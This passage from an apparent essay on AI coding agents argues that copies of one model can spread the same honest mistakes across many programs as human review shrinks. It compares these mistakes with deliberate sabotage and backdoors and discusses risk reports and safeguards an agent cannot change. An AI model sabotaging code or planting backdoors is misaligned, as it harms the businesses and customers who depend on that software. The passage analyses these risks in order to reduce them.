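2. Agents make many more changes than people did, and people read a smaller share of them.
3. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and later changes build on them.
4. Therefore, agents could cause serious harm without anyone intending it.

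At the company that doubled its output with AI, people also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, so the number without human review rose from about 2.3 to 14 per developer each month. If one pull request in 10,000 contained a serious mistake, the company's 802 developers would now produce about 3.5 such mistakes a month, up from 1.7. AI reviewers would catch some of them.

Programs maintained by the same model can share its mistakes, which makes the harm harder to contain. If 100 bicycle shops each hire their own programmer, a few may get weekend bills wrong, but if all 100 use the same model, they could all make the same billing mistake on the same Saturday. An attacker who found a security hole in one shop's program could also try it on the other 99.

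Agents' commits in public projects removed slightly more code smells than they added, and people are careless too, so using people instead of agents might mean worse code and slower repairs. But the same commits made the projects less secure overall, and serious harm depends on the worst mistakes rather than on average quality. Nobody knows whether people would have done better.

A second objection is that careless mistakes are less dangerous than deliberate ones because nobody chooses where they go or hides them, so tests and customers will find many of them. This is true of each mistake, but honest mistakes may be thousands of times more common than sabotage. If a company's checks miss 5% of 1,000 serious mistakes and 80% of two acts of sabotage, an average of 50 mistakes and 1.6 acts of sabotage get through. Each act of sabotage would then have to do about 30 times as much damage as a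 mistake for sabotage to be the bigger problem. A backdoor could well do that much damage, though a wrong weekend bill would not.

Anthropic's risk ratings no longer cover most of this danger. The February report listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of catastrophe. The April report excluded "honest mistakes", though it still covered harmful side effects of actions that the model should have known were wrong. Mowshowitz criticizes the August report for leaving out sloppy code and honest mistakes too. There is a case for the exclusion, because investigating hidden goals requires different methods from investigating bugs. But a "low" rating does not show that unsupervised maintenance is safe.

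Maintenance tests are much better evidence about carelessness than about sabotage. They measure how often agents break things, and an honest agent doesn't choose when to make mistakes, as a saboteur could. A low regression rate over thousands of varied changes would therefore be a good reason to worry less about accidents, at least for similar work.

Some precautions work whatever the agent's motives. The shop could have its payment system hold any bill that is less than half the normal hourly rate for the hire, under a rule the agent has no permission to change. That would stop the €8 charge for a 50-hour hire, whether the agent had forgotten about weekends or wanted the shop to lose money.
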